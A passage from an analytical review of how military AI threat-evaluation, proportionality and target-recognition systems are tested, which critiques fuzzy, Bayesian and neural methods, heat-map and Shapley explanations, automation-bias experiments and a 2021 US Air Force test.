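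Azimirad and Haddadnia tested the system on four simulated tracks, each with six readings over about a minute.

| Movement of the aircraft | Range in nautical miles | Final threat rating |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches | 180 → 30 | 0.84 |
| Leaves | 15 → 140 | 0.12 |
| Leaves, then returns | 15 → 166 → 40 | 0.81 |
| Approaches, then leaves | 180 → 40 → 170 | 0.55 |

Azimirad and Haddadnia conclude from the results that the system is correct, accurate and reliable. The ranking is plausible, since the two aircraft that end up approaching get the highest ratings. But Azimirad and Haddadnia had no independent ratings to compare with these, and they leave it to future work to find out whether air-defence experts would agree.

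The tracks also differ in whether the aircraft has fired. That input is "yes" on three tracks and "no" on the one that ends at 0.12, so some of the difference between 0.12 and 0.55 may come from the firing rather than the flight path. The flights are also physically impossible. The first aircraft covers 150 nautical miles in about a minute, which would take a speed of about 9,000 knots, but its speed input never exceeds 1,040. The test is effectively a series of separate inputs rather than continuous flights, and it shows little about how the rating would behave on a real radar track.

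*Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (Das, 2019) used a larger simulation. The evaluator takes range, velocity, altitude, angle of attack and type of target, with three labels each, and the aircraft's presumed intent. Das lists ten kinds of intent, such as strike, escort and reconnaissance, which the printed rules group into five pairs, so there are 3⁵ × 5 = 1,215 possible rules. Das wrote only a minimal set and let the software interpolate the rest. This saves a lot of work, but it means no expert has approved most of the combinations.

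The user also sets a "conflict level" from 0 (peacetime) to 1 (full-scale war), which changes how the system interprets intent. The same track can therefore get a different rating if the user thinks the political situation is worse. To reconstruct a rating, an auditor would need a record of that setting as well as the radar data.

In the simulated raid, fighters, bombers, cruise missiles and a drone attacked a runway while jamming the defenders' radar. The evaluator ranked a fast group of aircraft within 100 km above a slower cruise missile more than 200 km away. It also ranked a nearby cargo aircraft with hostile intent above a more lethal aircraft at long range. These rankings look reasonable, but they follow from the rules Das wrote. The simulation is a good way to catch programming errors, but it provides no independent evidence that the rules are right. The scenario also has problems,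 including A-10 attack aircraft flying at Mach 2.5, although the real A-10 can't reach the speed of sound.

Das also explained the system's reasoning to users, who found it logical and its conclusions useful. The paper doesn't say how many users there were or what they were asked. Their approval is some evidence that people can follow the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are good.

*A Dynamic Threat Assessment Method for Multi-Target Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), from China's Academy of Military Sciences, ranks drones by capability, opportunity and intention, and combines assessments made at several points in time. It uses a version of TOPSIS, which scores each option by how close it comes to an ideal one. An auditor of this method mostly has to examine weights and scoring functions, and a statement such as "capability counts for 40 per cent" is harder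 to check against an officer's experience than a rule about a low, fast aircraft.

### Bayesian and evidential alternatives

A fuzzy rule needs a value for every input it mentions, and in a raid some values will be missing. An aircraft may fail an identification friend or foe (IFF) check because it is hostile or because its equipment is broken. Johansson and Falkman (2008), in *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation*, built an evaluator that can handle imperfect observations. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that influence it.

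Hammond (2017), in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, a report from Australia's defence science agency, works through a small example. The chance that a target is capable of attacking is 0.9. A capable target has hostile intent with probability 0.7, and an incapable one with probability 0.2. The last table gives the probability that the target is a threat:

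| Capable | Hostile intent | Probability of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | 0.1 |
| No | No | 0 |

The network multiplies the probabilities along each possible combination and adds the results: 0.9 × 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 + 0 = 0.661. This calculation works without knowing whether the target is capable. If an analyst later confirms that it is, the same tables give 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, and if it isn't, they give 0.04.

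A person can check these tables just as they can check fuzzy rules, but the numbers to fill them are hard to find. Das chose fuzzy logic partly because the prior probabilities that a Bayesian network needs are not always available. It is hard to see where anyone would get a reliable figure for how often capable aircraft are hostile.

Hammond prefers evidential networks, which can leave part of the belief unassigned. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 70 to 90 per cent chance that a target with an active fire-control radar will launch a weapon. The network assigns 0.70 to "will launch" and 0.10 to "will not launch", and leaves 0.20 as "don't know". A Bayesian network would need a single figure, and Hammond objects that such a network can't distinguish equal probabilities from complete ignorance. Fuzzy ratings have a similar weakness, since a middling rating can hide a conflict between rules,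 as in the review controller.

Hammond argues that evidential networks are more likely to give realistic priorities because they can represent uncertainty and ignorance, but concedes that the mathematics is significantly more complex. That would make it harder for an auditor to redo the calculation by hand. Hammond's criticism of rule-based systems applies to rules with true-or-false answers. Fuzzy rules allow answers in between, but by themselves they can't record that the answer is unknown.

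Some researchers combine the two approaches. Mei (2013), in *Air Defense Threat Evaluation using Fuzzy Bayesian Classifier*, assumes that a degree of membership can be read as a conditional probability. For example, if 400 knots is "fast" to degree 0.5, that could mean that half of all officers would call it fast. A practical advantage is that a designer could check this value by asking officers.

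Comparing such different systems requires a measure that favours none of them. *A survivability-based testbed for comparing threat evaluation algorithms* (Johansson and Falkman, 2008) uses the survival of the assets a force is defending. Weapons are assigned to targets according to their threat values, so a bad ranking should lead to more losses. The measure depends on how the simulation allocates weapons and how the simulated enemy behaves, but not on expert opinion about the right rating. It also needs a penalty for shooting down the wrong aircraft, since a system that rated everything as a threat might protect a base well until the ammunition ran out.

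### Rules that change with the operator

Writing hundreds of rules by hand takes a long time, and rules that suit one theatre may not suit another. *Adaptive fuzzy based threat evaluation method for air and missile defense systems* (Tuncer and Cirpan, 2023) automates much of this work. The first version of the rules is generated from a survey of air-defence operators. The system then adjusts itself to the operational context in near real time, through interaction with its user. ASELSAN, a Turkish defence company, supported the research.

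Because the initial rules come from a survey of several operators, they depend less on one engineer's idea of a dangerous aircraft. The later adjustment could catch changes that no sensor check would reveal, such as the relief flights in the earlier example. If operators keep lowering the rating of aircraft on that approach, an adaptive system can learn from those corrections without waiting for an engineer to revise the rules.

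How readable the system remains depends on what the adjustment can change. In the earlier threat evaluator, medium speed scores 50 and fast scores 90, and "fast" rises from 0 at 300 knots to 1 at 500, so an aircraft at 500 knots gets 90. Suppose that after some weeks of corrections, "fast" rises from 0 at 450 knots to 1 at 650, while "medium" falls over the same range. The same aircraft is now fast to degree 0.25 and medium to degree 0.75, so it gets 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 50 = 60. The rule still reads "if the speed is fast, the threat is 90", so an auditor who compared only the wording of the rules would miss the change.

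Anyone can still inspect the current version by plotting its curves, but the auditor can no longer be sure that the version approved in March is the one in use in June. The unit would have to store every change, with its time and the correction that caused it. If each operator or context has its own settings, the auditor has several rule bases to compare.

Because the system adjusts to its user, agreement with the user is also a poor test of it. An operator who wrongly dismisses slow drones will train the system to dismiss them too, which raises agreement. This is a serious objection to using such a system to check the operator. A cautious unit could have the software propose adjustments during operations without applying them. A second officer would then test them against stored tracks, including some of rare but dangerous objects, before approving them. The system would adapt more slowly,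 but a tired operator could not gradually remove a safeguard unnoticed.

### A fuzzy model of proportionality, with four experts

Proportionality is harder to test than threat evaluation because analysts can at least establish after a raid which aircraft attacked, whereas no later event shows how much civilian harm would have been excessive.

Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg (2020), in *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment for targeting*, built a fuzzy model to assess attacks on computer systems. They drew on interviews with forty military commanders, two military exercises and case studies of five operations, including the Stuxnet attack on Iran. The model's first stage estimates what an attack would do to the target and to other systems, the second classifies these effects as military advantage, military disadvantage or collateral damage, and the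 third returns "disproportional" or "not disproportional". Under one of the final rules, an attack that affects only objects is disproportional if the military advantage is low and the collateral damage is high.

The test of the model used two invented cases and four experts, each with more than 15 years of military and technical experience. In the first case, terrorists plan to fly a drone with 3 kg of explosive at a president giving a speech in a city centre. The proposed attack on the drone uses malware to make it fly at random, so that it will probably miss the president but may come down on someone else. Three experts called this disproportional and one called it proportional. In the second case, attackers disable a civilian fuel pump to keep a ship carrying chemical weapons in port. All four experts called that proportional. The model's result matched the majority view in both cases.

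The paper reports the share of experts who agreed with the model as its accuracy, which was 75 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second. The model gave only two answers, and coin tosses would match the majority on both one time in four. The experts also supplied the estimates that the researchers fed into the model, so the agreement is partly between the experts' own judgements. Three of them rated the model useful and one was neutral, which is encouraging for a prototype but does not measure its error rate.

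The experts also suggested ways to reduce the harm, which the model can't do. When the researchers asked them about the first case, they proposed jamming the drone's data link, taking full control of the drone and landing it somewhere safe, or moving the speech. A commander who received only the answer "disproportional" would still have to think of these options.

Because the paper prints its membership functions, a reader can find faults that two test cases could not reveal. The first stage identifies the type of harm to civilian systems, and the designers placed nine types on a scale from 0 to 1. Injury or loss of life peaks at 0.166, "alter" (changing data or behaviour) at 0.277 and "disclose" (revealing information) at 0.388. These types have no natural order, but the software averages them as if they did. Suppose one rule predicts a death and another, equally strong, predicts a leak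 of information. The average is 0.277, which means "alter", a result neither rule predicted, and the possible death is lost from this part of the calculation. The outputs in the two test cases were close to single peaks, so there is no sign that this happened there.

The final scale has a similar problem. "Not disproportional" covers 0 to 0.5 and "disproportional" covers 0.5 to 1, and both triangles fall to zero at 0.5. If two rules with opposite conclusions apply equally, the average is 0.5, which belongs to neither category. A commander would most want advice when the rules are most evenly divided. Each rule is readable, but someone who read only the rules would miss both faults.

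### The neuro-fuzzy version

Maathuis and Scharringa's *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2025) moved from written settings to learned ones. Their model is an adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system (ANFIS), a common design that arranges a fuzzy calculation as a five-layer network so that training can adjust it. Under the one rule they print, an attack is highly disproportional if it is expected to cause few injuries, many deaths and damage to civilian objects in return for a very low military advantage.

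To follow the layers, suppose a second rule has the same conditions, except that the military advantage is low instead of very low, and rates the attack as slightly disproportional. Suppose also that the model scores the two ratings as 2 and 1. The second rule and all the numbers below are invented.

| Layer | Calculation | Printed rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fuzzification | Degree to which each condition holds (injuries, deaths, objects, advantage) | 0.8, 0.5, 1, 0.75 | 0.8, 0.5, 1, 0.25 |
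| 2. Rules | Multiply the degrees to get the rule's strength | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3. Normalisation | Divide by the total strength, 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4. Defuzzification | Multiply by the rule's score | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 5. Output | Add the results | 1.75 | |

The result, 1.75, is closest to 2, so the attack counts as highly disproportional. Maathuis and Scharringa trained their models for 13 passes through the data. The training determined, among other things, the membership curves for collateral damage and military advantage, which is the process Hüllermeier distrusts. A military lawyer would have to look at the fitted curve to learn how many deaths count as "high".

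The experiments covered four variants. Two classify attacks as proportional or disproportional, and the other two use four levels. In each pair, only one counts psychological harm to civilians as collateral damage.

| Variant | Levels | Psychological harm | Accuracy | F1 score | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | Excluded | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Second | 2 | Included | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
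| Third | 4 | Excluded | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Fourth | 4 | Included | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

The F1 score combines how many cases of a class the model finds with how many of the cases it assigns to that class belong there. Maathuis and Scharringa conclude that the first and fourth variants show potential and suggest that proportionality may be easier to model either very simply or in more detail.

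Chance is another explanation. The fourth variant gets the exact level right in 68 per cent of cases. Merging its three levels of disproportionality into one would leave those answers correct, so it would separate proportional from disproportional attacks at least 68 per cent of the time. The second variant makes only that simpler distinction but scores 64 per cent, which is odd if both were tested on the same cases. The paper doesn't give the size of the dataset, but with 100 test cases the margin of error on a score of 68 per cent would be about 9 points either way, more than the 4-point difference.

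It is also unclear whether 0.72 is good. If 70 per cent of the test attacks were proportional, a program that always answered "proportional" would score 0.70. The paper compares the four variants only with one another, so no baseline supports its claim to be more accurate than existing models. Nor does any experiment test its claim about explainability, for example by checking whether lawyers who read the rules can predict the model's answers.

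If the evaluator wrongly blocks a lawful attack, the commander may lose a military opportunity, but if it wrongly approves a disproportional one, civilians may be killed unlawfully. Suppose the first variant assessed 100 attacks and its F1 score refers to the disproportional class. Its published accuracy of 0.72 and F1 score of 0.63 would then mean that it correctly identified 24 disproportional attacks and 48 proportional ones, and got 28 wrong. If all 28 errors were false alarms, it identified every disproportional attack. If all 28 were disproportional attacks that it approved, it identified only 24 out of 52. The published figures are consistent with both cases, and a count of each kind of error would show how many disproportional attacks it approved.

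Even that count would measure only agreement with whoever labelled the cases. The paper doesn't explain where the labels came from, and it acknowledges that "excessive" is partly subjective and depends on context. The four experts in the 2020 study split three to one on a single case. In a useful test, several military lawyers would label each case separately and the results would include how often they agreed, because a model can hardly be expected to agree with them more often than they agree with one another.

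The choice between the variants is partly a legal question. The treaty rule lists loss of civilian life, injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects, but does not name psychological harm. The earlier cyber model excludes psychological effects from the legal assessment and includes them in wider operational planning. Choosing the variant with the higher accuracy would settle a question of law on a difference of a few points, measured on an unknown number of cases.

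### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests a fuzzy component and a neural one on the same targeting task under the same change of conditions. The networks in the previous section classified images, while the fuzzy systems in this one rated tracks or judged cases. The networks' scores fell sharply in new scenes, but no one has tested the fuzzy systems as hard, so the results don't show that fuzzy systems are more robust.

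The comparison would have to use tracks, since fuzzy rules can't process raw pixels. Researchers could simulate 2,000 physically possible flights and have at least five air-defence officers rank them in small groups. Three evaluators would then do the same task with the same inputs: a set of rules written by other officers, a neuro-fuzzy system that starts with those rules and adjusts them to the data, and an ordinary neural network. The rule writers could study the training flights but not the test flights, and the researchers would freeze all three systems before the test. The network should also include a published remedy for false confidence, as a careful developer would use one.

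The test would include ordinary flights and three kinds of change. In the first, familiar aircraft would appear with noisy readings or no IFF result. The second would add slow attack drones, which were absent from both the training flights and the officers' instructions. In the third, relief flights would start using an approach that had previously indicated an attack. All three systems would probably fail on the third change at first, because nothing in the inputs would look unusual.

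Besides comparing rankings, the researchers should count how many dangerous aircraft each system places near the bottom of its list and how many harmless ones it places near the top. They could also connect each evaluator to the same weapon-assignment program and compare losses, as in Johansson and Falkman's testbed, with a heavy penalty for shooting down a relief flight.

The most informative part would be a repair test after the failures. Separate teams would each receive one of the systems and a list of its mistakes, and have a day to find the cause and fix it. The researchers would record how long each team took, whether its diagnosis was right and whether the repair made the system worse at evaluating ordinary flights. Advocates of fuzzy logic should expect the teams with fuzzy systems to win easily, since an officer can read a rule about slow aircraft and change it. But finding the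 faulty rule among 331 overlapping ones might take longer than retraining a small network on fifty new tracks.

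## Experiments on whether explanations are faithful and useful

Designers of both kinds of component promise that explanations will help people catch mistakes. To do that, an explanation has to be faithful, meaning it reports what the component actually used, and useful, meaning people decide better with it than without it. A faithful explanation isn't always useful. When a network mistakes a pipe truck for a missile launcher, as in the earlier example, a heat map might correctly highlight the pipes. One officer may look more closely and recognise them, while another may see a launch tube, as the network did. Researchers can test faithfulness on the software alone, but they need experiments with people to measure usefulness.

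### How Grad-CAM draws a heat map

Many radar studies use Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017. *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Grad-CAM works and proposes a replacement.

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid records where one learned pattern appears and how strongly. To explain a "launcher" label, Grad-CAM calculates a gradient for every cell, which is how fast the raw launcher score would rise if the cell's value rose slightly. It averages the gradients across each grid to get one weight per grid, multiplies every cell by its grid's weight and adds the grids together. It then sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to cover the image.

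In an invented example with two grids of four cells, the average gradients are 0.5 and 0.2:

| Part of the image | Grid 1 (metal edges) | Grid 2 (rough ground) | Heat (0.5 × grid 1 + 0.2 × grid 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |

The top left is hottest, so the map attributes the label mainly to metal edges.

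Two of these steps lose information. If the gradients in a grid are 0.4 in the top two cells and −0.4 in the bottom two, they average zero, so Grad-CAM leaves out the whole grid even though a change in any cell would change the score. Setting negative totals to zero also removes the parts of the image that counted against the label, which an officer reviewing a doubtful launcher identification would particularly want to see.

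### How Shapley values divide a score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. For an image, the players can be regions, and the winnings are the raw score for a class. The software hides different combinations of regions and records the score each time. Suppose there are only two regions, the vehicle and the ground:

| Visible regions | Raw score for the correct class |
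|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Vehicle only | 5 |
| Ground only | 4 |
| Both | 6 |

If the vehicle appears first, it raises the score from 1 to 5, a gain of 4. If it appears after the ground, it raises the score from 4 to 6, a gain of 2. Its Shapley value is the average of the two gains, 3. The ground adds 3 if it appears first and 1 if second, so its value is 2. The two values add up to 5, the whole rise from 1 to 6, and the vehicle gets 60 per cent of the credit.

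Each extra region doubles the number of combinations. Treating every pixel of a 128 × 128 image as a separate region would require 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ versions of the image, so researchers use a few large regions or estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

The result also depends on what the software puts in place of a hidden region. Suppose the blank area around the vehicle lowers the network's score for the vehicle alone from 5 to 3. The vehicle now adds 2 in either order and the ground adds 3, so the ground gets 60 per cent of the credit. A different way of hiding the ground has reversed the ranking, even though the network is the same. Li and colleagues, who measured Shapley values for radar networks, filled hidden regions with random noise that looked unlike vehicle, ground or shadow.

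### What radar studies found

Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network that was 97.6 per cent accurate on MSTAR. They found that the network relied on clutter for 6 of the 10 classes.

*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) came to the opposite conclusion, that a network trained on MSTAR used only the target and not the clutter. The study combined Grad-CAM with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs around one case, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values.

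Both studies could be right about their own networks, because networks differ greatly in how much they rely on clutter. Li and colleagues attributed 27 per cent of the decision to clutter and 53 per cent to the vehicle in AM-CNN, but 50 per cent to clutter and 27 per cent to the vehicle in ConvNeXt-Tiny. The two networks had similar test accuracy, at 97.2 and 98.2 per cent respectively. Still, AM-CNN relied on clutter least of the eight networks, and its share was well above zero.

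Some of the clutter's share may be harmless. In all eight networks, the vehicle and the clutter together raised the score by more than the sum of their separate contributions, and Shapley values split this joint gain between the two regions. Part of the gain may come from the contrast between the vehicle's edge and the ground, which is legitimate evidence of shape. But edge contrast can't explain another of Li and colleagues' results. In a network called A-ConvNet, the vehicle had a negative Shapley value for the four classes that stood out least from the ground, which means that replacing the vehicle with noise raised the score for the correct class on average.

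In *PAHD*, Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues (2024), from the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory, designed a network whose explanations are meant for commanders. It shows the most influential pixels in red, along with the probabilities of the leading classes. They report that correct labels rested mainly on the vehicle and its shadow, while wrong ones often relied on the background. They suggest that commanders take this into account when the classifier is wrong.

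A commander doesn't know in advance which labels are wrong, though, so the red pixels help only if they fall on the background much less often when the label is right. The paper shows a few sample images but doesn't count how often this happens with right or wrong labels. The network was 99.2 per cent accurate on MSTAR, which means 8 wrong labels in 1,000. Suppose, for illustration, that the red pixels fall on the background for all 8 wrong labels and for 30 per cent of the 992 correct ones. The commander would see 306 suspicious maps, 298 of them for correct labels. In the paper's two samples with wrong labels, the top probabilities were only 46 and 27 per cent, so a simple confidence threshold would have caught both without a map.

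### Tests of the maps themselves

Adebayo and colleagues published the best-known test of heat maps in 2018, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which erased what it had learned. A faithful map should then change substantially. Maps from Grad-CAM and plain gradients did change, but those from guided backpropagation changed very little and still showed the outlines of objects, as a simple edge detector would. A person looking at such a map could easily believe that the network had recognised the object.

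Passing this test is a minimum requirement. It shows that the map depends on the weights, but the map could still highlight the wrong region.

Some radar researchers still judge heat maps by eye. In a recent study, Sun and colleagues trained a network to recognise three kinds of ship and aircraft, then compared six kinds of heat map on 14 images. They preferred their own method, MS-CAM, because its maps covered the targets almost completely. Grad-CAM highlighted the background in some images, which they attributed to the way radar forms an image. But the network may have used the background, in which case Grad-CAM's maps were accurate and a map confined to the target was misleading.

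MS-CAM also multiplies each feature map by the radar image, which could produce tidy maps regardless of what the network used. Suppose the network responds equally to a ship and to the sea beside it, with a value of 0.5. If the ship's brightness is 0.9 and the sea's is 0.1, the products are 0.45 and 0.05, so the ship looks nine times as important. Such a map may be good for drawing a box around a ship, which Sun and colleagues also tried, but it is weak evidence of how the network reached its label.

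A better test uses data where the researchers know the right explanation. Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and Iakovidis (2026), in *Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Prediction for Trustworthy Decision-Making in Maritime*, generated ten datasets in which only three inputs affected the answer. They trained an ordinary network and one with a fuzzy final layer, then measured how well several gradient methods identified those three inputs. A score of 1 means full agreement:

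| Explanation method | Ordinary network | With a fuzzy final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Expected gradients | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The simplest of these methods did best. Multiplying the gradient by the input, which resembles the doubtful step in MS-CAM, lowered agreement from 0.88 to 0.64. The data were tables of numbers with a simple pattern, so the ranking may differ for radar images. But the methods differed enough to show that the choice of method can change the explanation of the same network. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also repeated the 2018 randomisation tests, and their explanations passed.

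Each heat map also describes only one image. Cui, Yang and colleagues point out in *Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping* that these maps can't show how the important regions shift as the input changes. An engineer can find out by changing the input. If the map highlights the ground, the engineer can swap in different ground and see whether the label changes, as in the masking and clutter-swapping experiments described earlier. A map is most useful for suggesting what to test next.

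### When the rules are the explanation

A fuzzy system doesn't need a second method to explain its output, because the rules that produce a recommendation also produce its explanation. Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center make this argument about a system that plans missions for drone swarms in *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems*. One such explanation is "the risk is high and the task has low priority, so postpone it". Özcan and colleagues contrast this with explanations that don't accurately reflect how a system reached its decision.

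The argument is right, provided that the display includes every rule that applied and its weight. That list can be long and hard to read, but a shorter one could leave out most of what determined the result. Suppose a threat evaluator has seven inputs and a complete rule base, and each input value falls halfway between two neighbouring sets. Two sets apply for each input, so 2⁷ = 128 rules apply at once, each with less than 1 per cent of the weight. A screen that showed three of them would account for only 2.3 per cent of the calculation. If each value belonged to one set to degree 0.8 and to its neighbour to degree 0.2, the strongest rule would still have only 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, of the weight.

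Training can also change what the words mean, as in the earlier example where operators' corrections shifted the curve for "fast". In the drone system, reinforcement learning adjusts the boundaries of the fuzzy sets and the weights of the rules, but it can't rewrite the rules. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that tuning can make the system less intuitive even though the rules keep their form. They propose restricting the adjustments and checking the quality of the explanations as the system learns.

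In some systems described as neuro-fuzzy, the readable rules aren't the ones that produced the answer. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues built a network that detects wear in a warship's engines, and its fuzzy layer works on unnamed internal features. To get readable rules, a separate program fits a small fuzzy decision tree to the network's answers for cases similar to the one being explained. The rules are therefore a post-hoc explanation, like a heat map. They were fairly faithful on the artificial data, where the tree's agreement scores averaged above 0.90.

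The labels in these rules are easy to misread because they describe only nearby cases. In one example, "low" exhaust pressure runs from 1.0475 to 1.0505 bar and "high" from 1.0495 to 1.0525, so the two ranges overlap and together span only 0.005 bar. An engineer who read "exhaust pressure is low" without the numbers could look for a fault that doesn't exist. An auditor who finds readable rules in a neuro-fuzzy system should therefore ask whether the system used them or another program fitted them afterwards.

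### People identifying aircraft with machine advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to machine advice in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's, based on the shapes of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person made ten identifications of partly obscured aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received advice attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

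People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. But changing an answer could also correct a mistake. The participants also had good reason to want help, since they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Those who got all five right changed their answers less often.

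Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared the cadets with 702 participants from the first experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against a guide.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
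| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all counted rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all counted rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the best measure of automation bias here because it adjusts for practice accuracy, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. After these adjustments, the cadets' rate is still less than half the public's, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public). Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may be responsible, but acknowledge that their comparison can't prove it. The groups also differed in place and year, as the cadets were all at one American academy in 2025, while the public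 sample came from nine countries in 2022.

The last row appears to show that both groups often rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that this was much more common than automation bias, but the number of rounds casts doubt on that. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, which is almost all of them, apparently including those where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right and received matching advice had no reason to switch, yet would be counted as having rejected it. If so, the 44.4 per cent is a poor measure of how often cadets distrusted a machine that was right.

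The same problem may make the difference in automation bias look too small. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. The cadets were much better in practice, so they probably had more correct answers to abandon.

Designers can use these experiments to estimate how large the problem may be, but not to judge whether explanations reduce it, because the advisers gave an answer without reasons. Results from cadets also may not hold for serving operators. Kahn and colleagues mention earlier surveys of military attitudes, in which some groups trusted AI in theory but were cautious about its proper use. Such surveys don't measure what people do when a piece of advice is wrong.

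Some explainable systems have been tested even less with users. In *A Fuzzy-Based Approach to Support Decision Making in Complex Military Environments*, Hanratty, Newcomb and colleagues (2017) used a simulation and a model of human performance to evaluate a fuzzy aid for intelligence analysts. This method can show how the aid might affect workload, but not whether real analysts would misunderstand a rule in ways the modellers didn't anticipate. Özcan and colleagues plan to test whether drone operators understand their fuzzy system better than one without readable rules. They expect better decisions and more trust, but have not yet reported results.

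### Explanations before use and during use

The best evidence that explanations are useful comes from development, before anyone relies on the system. Heiligers and Huizing's heat maps and Li and colleagues' Shapley values both revealed a reliance on clutter that was not apparent from test accuracy. Developers have time to compare several methods and confirm the result by testing on new terrain. They lose some work if a heat map misleads them, but an accurate one may prevent a failure when the system is used in another town. The equivalent for a fuzzy system is an officer reading the rules and objecting to one about slow aircraft.

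During operations, explanations may do harm by making wrong advice more convincing. Kahn and colleagues summarize a 2025 review of automation bias by Romeo and Conti, which found that both simplistic and mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. This makes it hard for designers to choose how many rules to use, because three may be too simple and 128 too demanding. The review found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically and verify the output independently.

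The aircraft experiments provide some indirect evidence of the same danger. Describing an AI adviser as extensively tested made the public about 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when an adviser, whether AI or human, was described this way. The paper gives inconsistent overall switching rates for the cadets, so the exact size of this effect is uncertain. In both experiments, the description increased reliance even though the advice was no more accurate, and a convincing heat map might have a similar effect.

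Time pressure could make this worse. In the first experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to follow AI advice in the harder rounds. Some of that increase was sensible, since those rounds could hide a feature people needed. But an officer with a queue of targets will have little time to work out whether a highlighted patch is a launch tube or a load of pipes.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether heat maps inform analysts or merely persuade them. Analysts would first record their own identification of a vehicle, then see the network's label with a real heat map, a fake map that always highlights the vehicle, or no map. If both maps made analysts equally likely to accept wrong labels, the real one would be persuading them without informing them. Researchers could test fuzzy rules similarly by showing some air-defence officers the rules that applied and others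 a plausible set that did not. To compare rules directly with heat maps, they would need a task that suits both, such as ranking aircraft from radar tracks, with a chart of the most influential inputs in place of a map. The most important measure is how many wrong recommendations people reject without also rejecting more of the right ones.

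## What reports from operations show

Reports from operations come mostly from officials' remarks, leaks and journalism. Unlike experimental results, they seldom include the number of cases or the correct answer for each. Maven reportedly helped to strike 13,000 targets in the war against Iran, and US missiles hit a school in the town of Minab during that war. These reports aren't enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody outside the military knows how many other targets were wrong, or how many of the 13,000 came from a recognition network and how many from existing lists.

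The reports are also a biased sample, because journalists hear about spectacular failures, while routine successes and failures kept secret go unrecorded. The reports can still establish that a certain kind of failure has happened, and sometimes how.

### The US Air Force test of 2021

The best-known failure of a targeting network happened in a test, not in combat. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official in the US Air Force, described it in 2021, and the news site Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental recognition program had performed well in ideal conditions, finding a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanted view. The Air Force then had it look for several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead.

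Simpson said that the program "actually was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". Both figures are approximate, and the article doesn't give the number of images, the accuracy in ideal conditions or the Air Force's method for scoring an image with several missiles. A score of 25 per cent could mean that the program missed three of four missiles, or that three of the four targets it identified were wrong.

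The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show which change caused the poor result. Shaya's radar experiments, which used a different task, suggest that a large change of angle can be enough by itself.

Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. That reasonably explains the low accuracy but only partly explains the high confidence. Training on overhead images would probably fix the errors on overhead views but leave the program just as overconfident about the next unfamiliar view, for the mathematical reasons given earlier. According to the article, the missing views are also hard to collect, because pedestrians are much easier to photograph from every angle than Chinese or Russian missiles.

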